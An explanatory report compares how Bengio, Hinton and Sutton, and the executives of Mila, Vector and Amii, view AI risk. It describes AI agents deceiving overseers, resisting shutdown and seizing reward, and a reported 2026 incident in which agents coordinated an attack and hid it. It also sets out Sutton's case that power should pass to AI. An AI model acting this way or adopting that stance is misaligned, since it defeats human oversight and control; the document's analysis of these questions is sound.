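# How the leaders of Mila, Vector and Amii differ on AI risk

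## Who speaks for Mila, Vector and Amii, and who signed the 2023 extinction statement?

Canada has three national AI institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton. They have had that status since 2017 under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which the research organisation CIFAR runs. Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, Geoffrey Hinton co-founded Vector, and Richard Sutton is the best-known researcher at Amii. All three computer scientists hold the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Hinton also won a Nobel Prize in physics.

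Bengio and Hinton warn of catastrophic risk, meaning possible harm on the scale of a whole society or more, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Sutton expects AI succession, in which leading power and influence pass from present-day humans to AI systems or technologically augmented humans, and thinks people should welcome it. The executives who run the institutes spend most of their public time on responsible AI, an approach centred on fairness, privacy, security, accountability and trustworthy use of AI in organisations.

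Scientists such as Yoshua Bengio at Mila and Richard Sutton at Amii mostly do not speak for their institutes, because of who holds which job at each one.

### What the institutes are for

The Alberta government and the University of Alberta set up Amii in 2002 as the Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning. According to Amii's website, it took its present name and became an independent non-profit in 2017. Vector launched the same year. Mila developed around Bengio at the Université de Montréal. Mila (2025) says it has more than 1,500 researchers and describes itself as the world's largest academic research centre for deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks on data.

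All three institutes rely on public money. The federal government provides some of it through the Pan-Canadian strategy, and CIFAR gives long-term funding to AI chairs, which are research posts for leading academics, at each institute, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. Ontario and industry also help to fund Vector. Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* lists more than thirty companies as sponsors, including Google, Nvidia and five of the big Canadian banks. Alberta has put about $100 million into Amii since 2002, and in July 2026 it announced $50 million over five years, according to Government of Alberta's *Putting Alberta's AI advantage to work* (2026). Five ministries, including those for health, education and social services, share the cost of the $50 million.

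The funders want both research and adoption in return. In 2025-26, Vector's researchers published 451 papers at leading conferences and journals, and Vector trained 5,343 people from industry to use AI in their daily business. Alberta wants Amii to help public services and local companies adopt AI. Amii also leads the National AI Literacy Initiative, which Ottawa announced in September 2026. The initiative offers free AI training to students, teachers and the general public.

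The federal strategy of 4 June 2026, AI for All, continues in this direction. Amii describes it as the next phase of the 2017 strategy. Its principles are trust, opportunity and sovereignty, and it makes safety and security "paramount", according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported $130 million for turning AI research into businesses, compared with $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), plus funding for roughly 70 more CIFAR chairs.

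The three institutes still take an interest in safety. All are partners in CAISI, and nine people from the Vector community joined its research programme in 2025-26. But their executives answer to funders who are paying for AI adoption, and that probably affects what the executives choose to talk about.

### Who holds which post

Bengio was Mila's scientific director until 28 March 2025, when Mila (2025) announced a newly created position for him, Founder and Scientific Advisor. Bengio said he changed roles because work on AI safety was taking up a great deal of time, which was "difficult to reconcile with the administrative obligations" of the directorship. He remained involved with Mila, keeping a seat on its Scientific Council, a CIFAR chair and dozens of graduate students.

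Laurent Charlin, an associate professor at the business school HEC Montréal, filled in as interim director until Hugo Larochelle took over permanently on 2 September 2025. Larochelle chairs the Scientific Council and steers the institute's research. He trained under Bengio in Montreal and then under Hinton in Toronto, and later ran Google's AI lab in Montreal. He was still in the post in June 2026, though McLauchlan gives his title as chief scientific officer.

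Valérie Pisano has led Mila since 2018. In November 2026 her profile page, Mila's *Valérie Pisano*, still listed her as president and chief executive. It also listed her as a member of the Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence and of the board of LawZero, the AI safety non-profit where Bengio is co-chair and scientific director. Bengio sits on the council too, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in October in *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council*. The roles of famous scientist and chief executive are therefore harder to separate at Mila than at Vector or Amii, because Bengio and Pisano hold different jobs but work together on safety both inside and outside the institute.

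Hinton's position at Vector is less clear. As of May 2023, he was its chief scientific advisor on a volunteer basis, and the Vector Institute's 2024-25 report still presented him as co-founder and chief scientific advisor. The following year's report doesn't list him among the leadership team, board, faculty members or affiliates. He may have stepped back, or Vector may not count an unpaid adviser as part of management. He probably still holds the title as of late 2026, but it is confirmed only up to the 2024-25 report.

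Glenda Crisp became Vector's president and chief executive on 21 April 2025, after 35 years in data and technology jobs, mostly in financial services, according to the Vector Institute (2025). She signed the 2025-26 report in that role. Her predecessor, Tony Gaffney, was chief executive when the extinction statement came out and later became special adviser to the chair of the board. Vector lists Daniel Roy as research director and Pascal Poupart as interim research director since January 2026.

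Sutton is Amii's chief scientific adviser, a title the Alberta government used for him in July 2026, and Cam Linke is its chief executive. Linke still held that post in September 2026, when he discussed the literacy programme in an interview (Nichols, 2026, *Q&A*).

None of the three scientists manages an institute. Bengio comes closest. He gave up the directorship of Mila, but as a member of its Scientific Council he has some say over research. Hinton's warnings about extinction and Sutton's arguments for succession do not commit Vector or Amii to a position, and neither Crisp nor Linke has to agree with them. A chief executive's words are better evidence of where an institute stands, but chief executives also have private opinions, and people sign open letters as individuals, with or without a board's approval.

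### The statement and what signing it meant

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for work to reduce the danger that AI wipes out humanity. It described this work as "a global priority" and put the danger in the same class as nuclear war and pandemics.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* to one sentence. In the introduction, CAIS explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make the growing number of worried experts visible to everyone, including each other. One sentence serves that purpose better than ten pages because it gives people less to object to.

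The CAIS statement's brevity also limits what a signature can prove. Its one sentence gives no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would come about. By contrast, the Pause letter, published two months earlier by the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Somebody could sign the CAIS statement while thinking the Pause letter a terrible idea, or put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and still want governments to work on it. Hinton's and Pisano's signatures therefore don't show that they share a forecast.

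The Center for AI Safety made clear in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had advanced, future systems in mind. Arguments about such systems often use three terms. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by acting over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Alignment means making a system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. Many signatories worry about a superintelligent agent that nobody has managed to align, though the statement doesn't commit anyone to that scenario.

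### The signatories, institute by institute

CAIS verified signatories by email or personal contact, so there is little reason to doubt the names that appear. Hinton is first on the list and Bengio second. Hinton's entry describes him as an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and doesn't mention Vector.

Everyone else's affiliations are harder to establish, because academics often have two or three employers and give only one. The table therefore separates signatories listed with an institute's name from those linked to it by other sources. For Vector, the second group consists of Hinton, who is a co-founder and adviser, and signatories who appear in the faculty and affiliate lists in its 2025-26 report.

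| Institute | Signatories who appear with the institute's name | Signatories with a link to it who appear under another affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Mila | Yoshua Bengio, Valérie Pisano, Timothy O'Donnell | Probably Foutse Khomh (CIFAR chair, Polytechnique Montréal) |
| Vector | Gillian Hadfield, Daniel Roy, Jeff Clune, Chris McIntosh | Geoffrey Hinton, David Duvenaud, Roger Grosse, Chris Maddison, Sheila McIlraith, Florian Shkurti, Tegan Maharaj, Nisarg Shah |
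| Amii | None found | None found |

Eight of Vector's 57 current faculty members, or about one in seven, signed the statement, as did three of its affiliates. These figures count people at Vector today, not those who were there in 2023; Shkurti, for example, became a faculty member only in the past year. Still, the group is sizeable and includes Roy, the research director, so Hinton was never the only person at Vector concerned about extinction.

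Pisano's entry matters most for telling personal views from institutional ones. She is listed as "Valerie Pisano, CEO, Mila", in the category that CAIS labelled "Other Notable Figures", and is the only chief executive of a Canadian national institute, past or present, in the long copy of the list. Her signature probably doesn't make the statement Mila's position, since nearly everyone on the list has a job title beside their name to identify them, and nothing in the list indicates that Mila's board endorsed the sentence. Her entry is undated, and CAIS kept accepting signatures after the launch, so she may have signed later than May 2023. Her signature does show that the person running Mila was willing to attach her title to a public warning about extinction.

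Sutton and Linke are both missing from the long copy of the signatory list, and nobody appears in it under Amii or the University of Alberta. Yet two of the researchers closest to Sutton did sign. Andrew Barto shared the Turing Award with him and co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by trial, error and reward. CAIS promoted the textbook when it introduced Barto in its press release, but didn't mention that Sutton was the other author. David Silver, one of the scientists behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, did his doctorate under Sutton in Alberta. People who helped build Sutton's field, some of them with Sutton, signed a statement that fits poorly with his view of the future, so the split over extinction does not run neatly between reinforcement learning researchers and the rest of AI.

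A name missing from a copy of the statement is very weak evidence that the person did not sign. The long copy lists many hundreds of names and then stops at a "Show More" button, with more names presumably behind it. A January 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* has the same sentence at the top but lists only fifty names, which do not include Pisano, Roy or Clune. Anyone working from that copy would have wrongly concluded that Mila's chief executive had not signed.

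The same caution applies to Gaffney, Larochelle and Charlin, who are also missing from the long copy. Even a complete list would not show why someone didn't sign. They may have refused, CAIS may never have approached them, or they may dislike open letters on principle. Sutton, at least, has explained his views at length, so there is no need to infer them from his absence from the list.

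## Why do Bengio and Hinton warn of catastrophe?

Bengio and Hinton both worry that machines that pursue goals and outthink people may take control from humans, whether or not anybody intended it. Both went public with this worry in the spring of 2023. They have since come to disagree on the remedy, mostly because Bengio now thinks he has a technical fix, while Hinton has nothing comparable.

### Bengio's change of mind

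Bengio had known the case for worrying about loss of control for more than a decade. He had read some of the safety literature, including a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and one of his students, David Krueger, had pressed the arguments on him, but none of it moved him much. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far enough away for people to enjoy AI's benefits first. He was also working to make AI smarter, and he wanted to feel good about his work.

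After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio and Hinton could no longer take comfort in thinking that human-level AI was far off. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that he, Hinton and their fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would match people, which researchers had once placed decades or even centuries away. Bengio credits his children with the rest of his change of mind. He told Wiblin that he couldn't live with himself if he carried on as before.

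In an October 2026 open letter to researchers at AI companies, Bengio (2026) called his earlier attitude "motivated reasoning". But Wiblin pointed out that sceptics explain away safety researchers' views in the same way, by saying they read too much science fiction. Bengio agreed that the only honest course is to answer the other side's arguments one by one.

Bengio's first public step was to sign the Pause letter, on 29 March 2023 according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. He gave his reasons in a blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that progress had sped up unexpectedly, and that he would probably have refused to sign such a letter a year earlier. Machines could now converse well enough to pass for human, and ChatGPT had intensified commercial competition, which gave the least cautious companies an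 advantage. He didn't think a six-month pause would be enough, but said "we have to start somewhere".

Bengio wrote surprisingly little about rogue AI in that post. He mentioned systems that do harm despite their programmers' objectives, but he mostly emphasized disinformation, concentrated power and people with bad intentions. He said it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", which gives great weight to the far future, because he considered harm to people alive today more tangible. His signature on the Pause letter is therefore poor evidence that he feared extinction in March 2023. He made the argument about extinction two months later.

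### How an agent becomes dangerous

Bengio laid out his argument in May 2023 in another post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, starting from two hypotheses. The first is that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence. The second is that a computer that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could copy itself onto other computers, pool what all the copies learned and read the whole internet fairly quickly. It could also draw on far more power. A brain runs on about 12 watts, while a computing cluster of the kind that trained the big language models of 2023 used roughly a million. Developers already know how to train goal-seeking systems with reinforcement learning, so if both hypotheses hold, somebody could build a superintelligent agent. That agent could do enormous damage if its goals didn't reliably include human well-being.

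AI could cause a catastrophe without malice. In Bengio's example, people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because nobody made clear what counted as harm and humans were the main obstacle. He compares such systems to corporations. Society wants useful goods from a corporation but tells it to maximise profit within the law, so it looks for loopholes and lobbies for new ones. More powerful corporations find more of them.

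*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why a superintelligent agent might resist being switched off. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent still exists, so self-preservation tends to emerge as a subgoal. Training methods also encourage self-preservation. Language models learn by imitating people, who want to survive. Reinforcement learning teaches a system to maximise reward, and the best way to do that, if feasible, is to seize the reward mechanism and stop anyone from taking it back.

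An agent weaker than its makers would have reason to hide all this and behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so. Developers would then learn very little from its good conduct in a safety test. Bengio and colleagues think a bargain with such an agent would probably last only as long as neither side could be sure of winning a fight. They see AI as closer to an invasive species, which competes for a native species' niche, than to a predator, which can't survive if it wipes out its prey.

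This argument depends on a long series of things that could happen, as Bengio admits. He claims that somebody could build a rogue AI, but leaves open how likely that is. He bases his call for action on the precautionary principle, under which people should check before going ahead when the harm may be extreme and nobody knows the odds. A reader who rejects that principle, or who expects alignment to be easier than Bengio does, can accept most of the earlier steps without sharing his alarm.

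The middle of the chain looks stronger than it did in 2023. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an interview covered by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton said the agents had been instructed to find a way to exploit a software flaw. He said they worked out how to collaborate, then deceived the human researchers to hide what they had done. Bengio devoted a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, to this and similar incidents. These incidents are good evidence that agents can deceive people and adopt aims nobody gave them, but they don't show whether an agent could win a contest with humanity, which is a much bigger question.

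### Scientist AI

Bengio's remedy is to build AI without goals. His proposed "Scientist AI" would model the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without favoring any answer. Wiblin compares it to a weather model, which has no preference about whether it rains.

Today's language models start by learning to predict what a person would write next, which mixes up what is true with what people say. Bengio would label most of the training text as "someone said X", with the source and date, and treat only things like measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code as fact. The system would then have to explain why people said what they did. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief. A user could ask whether X is true and get a probability, whereas a current model might answer as some human character would.

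Bengio also wants training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers never reward the predictor for what happens in the world after it answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this removes the pressure that turns a predictor into an agent. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a safety check, would push the risk of a given harm above a set threshold. Then they prove a limit on the chance that training produces one. In simplified notation:

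P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the highest share of dangerous predictors at any error level, among all the predictors that training could start from. C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that all understate the danger and are consistent with each other, and random errors rarely form that pattern. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards that pattern. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

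Those two numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue on general grounds that C and R are small, so the proof is only as reassuring as those arguments. They list requirements for the relabelling step but have no finished algorithm for it. Their result also does not cover honest mistakes, human misuse, interacting predictors, or agents built on top of the predictor.

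The predictor's first practical use would be as a guardrail on other people's agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and the surrounding software blocks the installation if the risk is above a limit that people set in advance. Companies already put monitors on their agents, but Bengio objects that those monitors are also language models and may themselves be deceptive.

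### LawZero and the race against time

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build this system. It began with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. These backers include the Gates Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Pause letter. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) put later funding from the Canadian and German governments at C$300 million.

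In January 2026 Bengio said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to solve the problem. He said he was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, but conceded that few others who work on catastrophic risk share this confidence.

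Wiblin raised critics' two main objections with Bengio in April. The method may prove less sound in practice than on paper, and it may arrive too late to matter because the leading companies are moving so fast and matching them costs so much. Bengio answered that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, that he sees no better path, and that it would be foolish to rely entirely on patching current systems. That is a good argument for funding LawZero, but it doesn't resolve the objection about timing.

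The two objections also make each other worse. LawZero is pursuing two approaches: fine-tuning existing models whose weights are public, which is quick but gives up the mathematical guarantees, and training new models from scratch, which keeps the guarantees but would cost billions of dollars at the scale of the leading systems. The approach more likely to be ready in time therefore lacks the guarantees.

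There's also a commercial problem, because customers want agents. One commenter on the interview compared an army whose AI advises soldiers where to aim with an army whose AI does the shooting, and expected the second to win. Bengio replies that an honest predictor can become an agent if someone keeps asking it which action would safely reach the user's goal. He told Wiblin that the same kind of mathematics could cover this version. The proof he and his colleagues published in July doesn't, so for now the safety case is for the non-agentic predictor, which customers want less.

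### Hinton's route to the same warning

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He said Google had acted very responsibly.

Hinton changed his mind after comparing brains with computers. He had long assumed that neural networks would improve as they became more like the brain, but by early 2023 he suspected that digital networks already had a decisive advantage. A network stores what it knows in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. Thousands of computers can run identical weights, study different material and then average the changes, so that every copy knows what all of them learned. People can't do this because each brain is wired differently, and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain. They have to share knowledge in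 sentences, which is much slower. Digital networks use far more energy than brains, but their knowledge can outlast any particular machine.

This is close to Bengio's second hypothesis. It makes a good case that AI could come to know far more than any person, but it gives no reason to think that AI would seek control. Hinton, like Bengio, relies on subgoals to argue that it would, though he explains the idea differently. In the September 2026 interview that Ma covered, he imagined an AI tasked with reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better, and didn't mean for it to kill them.

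Hinton grants a common objection to Bengio's virus example, that a superintelligence would surely understand what people meant. But a system can understand an intention without caring about it, and Hinton says the main concern of current systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". He thinks even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control, "because that's the way to get stuff done". On this view, people could lose control without anything going especially wrong, but extinction would require a further cause, such as a malicious user or a subgoal that people stood in the way of.

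### Where the 10 to 20% comes from

Hinton's best-known number is a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, but he has used it to mean different things. Answering questions in June 2024 at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, he put his own estimate of the existential threat above 50% and offered 10 to 20% as a figure that took account of people who worry less. On BBC Radio 4 that December, he gave 10 to 20% as the chance of human extinction within thirty years. In April 2025 he told CBS News there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking over, and called this "just a wild guess".

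The range has therefore covered two different events, extinction and takeover, and it is a compromise between Hinton's opinion and other people's. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the range was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). Huang is right that the range isn't a measurement. But the bus argument works for any risk that isn't tiny, so to defeat it Huang would have to show that the risk from AI is tiny.

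### Hinton's remedies

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton argued that people won't be able to keep a superintelligence submissive and should try to give it something like maternal instincts. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He had no method for giving an AI such instincts.

His policy proposals are more concrete. After a closed briefing for US senators in September 2026, he argued that AI developers, like drug companies, should have to prove to a regulator that their products are safe before selling them, with independent evaluators testing their models. He compared regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. In an October interview that Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarised in Chinese, he said that AI won't stop and that people shouldn't refuse to use it, but that they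 may have only a year or two to get the rules and safety tests ready. He himself discussed a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT and got results in minutes from experiments that would once have taken a week.

He has sounded gloomier since. In November he said that people might have been "better off never developing it", according to TechRadar's *'It might be that we would have been better off'*.

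### What they have signed together

Bengio and Hinton both signed the CAIS statement, but their most detailed joint position is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper published in *Science* in May 2024. They wrote it with 23 others, including four of the Vector signatories of the CAIS statement: Gillian Hadfield, Jeff Clune, Sheila McIlraith and Tegan Maharaj. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They said governments should set up expert institutions that can act quickly, require developers to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and give outside auditors access to advanced models. They also said developers should have to prove that their systems are safe. For exceptionally capable future systems, they wanted governments to be ready to license development, restrict how much a system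 may do on its own, and halt work if dangerous abilities appear. Hinton's comparison with drug approval is largely the same idea.

Both also signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. This is compatible with Hinton's steering wheel, despite the apparent conflict, because a regulator that withholds approval until a developer proves safety also acts as a brake for as long as nobody can prove it.

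On 13 October 2026, Bengio and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in making a narrower request, prompted by that year's containment failures. According to Constantin, the signatories want a global organisation to write rules for containing models capable of hacking and to keep a record of failures. Kervin (2026) reported in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* that the signatories also want such models cut off from the internet by default.

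### Where they differ

Bengio and Hinton differ most clearly over what a safe superintelligence would be like. Bengio wants to start with a system that has no goals, and wrote in 2023 that AI "should not be like us at all". Hinton expects powerful AI to have goals and hopes people can make human welfare the main one. If Bengio's mathematics works for real systems, Hinton's problem becomes much easier, because people would have an honest machine to check the others. Otherwise, Bengio has little more technical help to offer than Hinton does.

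Bengio's case depends less on numbers. He has given estimates, including about 20% for a catastrophic outcome in a 2023 interview with the Australian broadcaster ABC, but his argument to Wiblin would hold even if the chance were 1%. That makes it harder to refute but less useful to a government that has to weigh AI against other dangers, since many things might have a 1% chance of ending very badly.

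Hinton did not sign the Pause letter. He was still at Google when it came out, and he later said that the Chinese would keep working on AI even if Americans stopped. His recent proposals mostly concern what a national regulator should require of companies. Bengio thinks more about who will hold power. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is now probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent the accident. He wants a coalition of countries, democracies at first, that would promise to develop advanced AI safely, never use it to dominate others and share the benefits. In a way, he has returned to the worries about democracy and concentrated power that led him to sign the Pause letter.

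Hinton and Bengio also take different tones with the companies. In *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), Hinton said he was pleased that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is warning people about its own technology. Bengio, in his October letter, urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

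## Why does Sutton say people should welcome succession by AI?

Like Bengio and Hinton, Richard Sutton expects machines to become more intelligent than people and power to pass to them, but he thinks people should welcome the change.

Sutton held this view before ChatGPT, which did much to unsettle the other two leaders. In April 2022, he urged Alberta to try to understand intelligence well enough to create, or become, more intelligent beings, according to Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022). He compared the importance of doing so to that of the rise of human life on Earth.

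### The four steps

Sutton set out his argument most clearly in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
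4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is more or less inevitable. Patel told Sutton that he agreed with all four of his points. Sutton made the same points that month in a Shanghai keynote, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

This is only a prediction, so somebody could accept every step and still be horrified, just as most people accept that they will die without looking forward to it. Sutton acknowledged this when he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and that how to feel about it was a separate question. He had been less careful in June, when he told an audience in Singapore that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

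### How well the steps hold up

Sutton's argument starts from the fact that nobody runs the world, which is true today. But succession is inevitable only if countries are also unable to agree about AI for as long as it takes to build superintelligence. They could agree about AI without agreeing on much else. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the 1987 treaty limiting the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A treaty on AI would be much harder, because those chemicals had substitutes and superintelligence could be worth a fortune to whoever builds it first. Even so, Bengio wants his coalition of countries to produce such an agreement, which Sutton's argument assumes is impossible.

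Sutton would prefer Bengio's efforts to fail. He told the Bulgarian news agency BTA that he strongly opposed a United Nations framework for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities (*2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton*, 2025). His opposition is slightly odd if nobody can stop succession anyway. Sutton could answer, as he seems to believe, that failed attempts at control also do damage, by causing conflict or giving some government too much power. But while that is a reason to dislike regulation, it doesn't show that regulation would fail.

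Given enough time, researchers will probably work out how intelligence works, but AI could gain a lot of power before they do. Companies built today's language models with a fairly poor understanding of how the models work. This strengthens Sutton's prediction but weakens the case for his optimism, because he expects people to understand the new beings.

Sutton's claim that researchers won't stop at human level depends heavily on the absence of any world authority, since countries would have to agree to stop. He also gave a technical reason, telling Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas people could copy what one AI has learned into the next. Hinton makes nearly the same argument for why digital minds are superior.

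The remaining claim is that the most intelligent beings end up with the power. This seems true between humans and other animals, but much less true among humans, since few countries are run by their most intelligent citizens. However, the gap between a superintelligence and a person might be more like the gap between species, which would make the comparison with animals the relevant one.

Sutton sees the flow of power towards intelligence as a long-run tendency, and his argument doesn't depend on AI systems having a goal of taking control. Bengio and Hinton both worry about where that power will go. In Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who’s going to control that power?*, Bengio said that intelligence gives power and warned about who would hold it. Hinton told a 2023 conference that AI systems "may well develop the goal of taking control", according to BetaKit's *AI risks*, and that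 people would be in trouble if they did.

Sutton's conclusion that succession is inevitable also covers very different futures, so it doesn't help people choose between them. In one, billions of people gradually improve their own minds, which many would see as a continuation of human history. In another, a few augmented people rule everyone else, which would count as succession in Sutton's sense but would be close to the AI-backed dictatorship that Bengio fears.

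### Offspring and the age of design

Sutton gave Patel several reasons to welcome succession by AI. He said people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building one would be a great success for science and the humanities. He also thinks the state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

Sutton's broadest reason draws on the history of the universe, which he divides into four great stages: dust turned into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which can copy themselves without knowing how the copies work, as parents do when they have children. Engineers would understand a designed intelligence, so they could change it much faster, and it could design others. Sutton had already used the phrase "age of design" in the title of his first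 large public talk after the Turing Award, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, which he gave at Amii's annual conference in 2025.

The contrast between copying and designing is less clear than it sounds. Sutton wants AI that starts with almost no built-in knowledge and learns everything from experience. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, he imagined a core design of about five pages of code (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). Just as a geneticist can't tell a child's opinions from its DNA, a person could understand that code without understanding the beliefs and goals the system had developed after years of learning.

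It's also unclear why a later stage of the universe should be a better one. Sutton asks people to take the universe's viewpoint instead of a human one, but the universe has no preferences, even between stars and dust. Someone has to judge which stage is better, and the people Sutton is trying to persuade would be judging as humans.

Sutton seems to recognise this when he talks about AI as humanity's offspring. He says people can see AIs as their children and celebrate what the AIs achieve, or see them as strangers and be horrified. This feels to him like a choice, which he finds puzzling because people hold their views so strongly that they hardly seem able to choose them.

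Sutton told Jacobin in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that biological extinction was "not the point", because human understanding and consciousness could "go on without meat humans". In a 2015 talk, he had imagined AI killing everyone and asked whether that would be so bad. He has sounded milder more recently. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), an interviewer asked him whether success would make humans irrelevant. He said he didn't think so at all, and that the world would become more interesting for them.

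Sutton may have softened his position, or he may expect people to do well without regarding their survival as essential. The second reading fits his words better. If it is right, he disagrees with Bengio and Hinton about values, and no evidence about AI would settle that disagreement.

### Patel's objection

Patel accepted the prediction but not the comfort that Sutton took from kinship. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and that anyone who knew the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. By his reasoning, kinship can't be enough to make AI successors good, because it isn't enough to make human ones good.

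Sutton replied that most people have little influence over the future anyway, since they don't decide who controls nuclear weapons and, even in democracies, have little control over their governments. Patel then brought up the Bolshevik Revolution, arguing that a Russian fed up with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it.

Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled to have things their way forever because humans were here first. He thinks people should concentrate on their own lives and families, which they can affect. He said it's "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one way, because other people will want it to go another way and the two sides will fight.

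This is decent advice for most people, but it works less well for AI researchers, who have far more influence than the average citizen over what these systems will be like. Sutton told Patel that the reward in reinforcement learning is arbitrary. For a chess program it is winning, and for a squirrel it might be getting nuts. So somebody has to choose an AI's reward, and those who choose it can't claim that they have no control over the future.

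Patel made roughly this point with his own comparison to children, saying that sensible parents don't plan for a son to become president but do try to raise someone honest who will refuse to do harm. He suggested AI developers could aim for the same. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this was no reason to give up on a good education.

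Sutton then offered his own principle, that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called it very important. He would reassure many of his critics if he could show how to meet it. Although a person can refuse a brain implant, it's hard to see how anyone could refuse to live in a world where AI holds most of the power. If succession is inevitable, it will happen whether or not people consent.

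### Cooperation instead of control

Sutton had already made the political side of his case in Toronto in 2023, in a conference session with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google. Gillian Hadfield, one of the Vector signatories of the CAIS statement, moderated. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are best, and asked who would get to define them for an AI. Sutton argued that people with different goals mostly live together, so there was no reason to assume that AI agents with their own goals would be a catastrophe. He also said that some might be more like citizens than tools, and that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be wrong.

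Sutton made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, which he didn't think should have this sort of freedom. Few people would disagree, but other systems are harder to classify. An agent that runs a company's computer network is a tool to the company, but it might also be clever enough to qualify for Sutton's freedoms, and Rifat's account includes no test for deciding.

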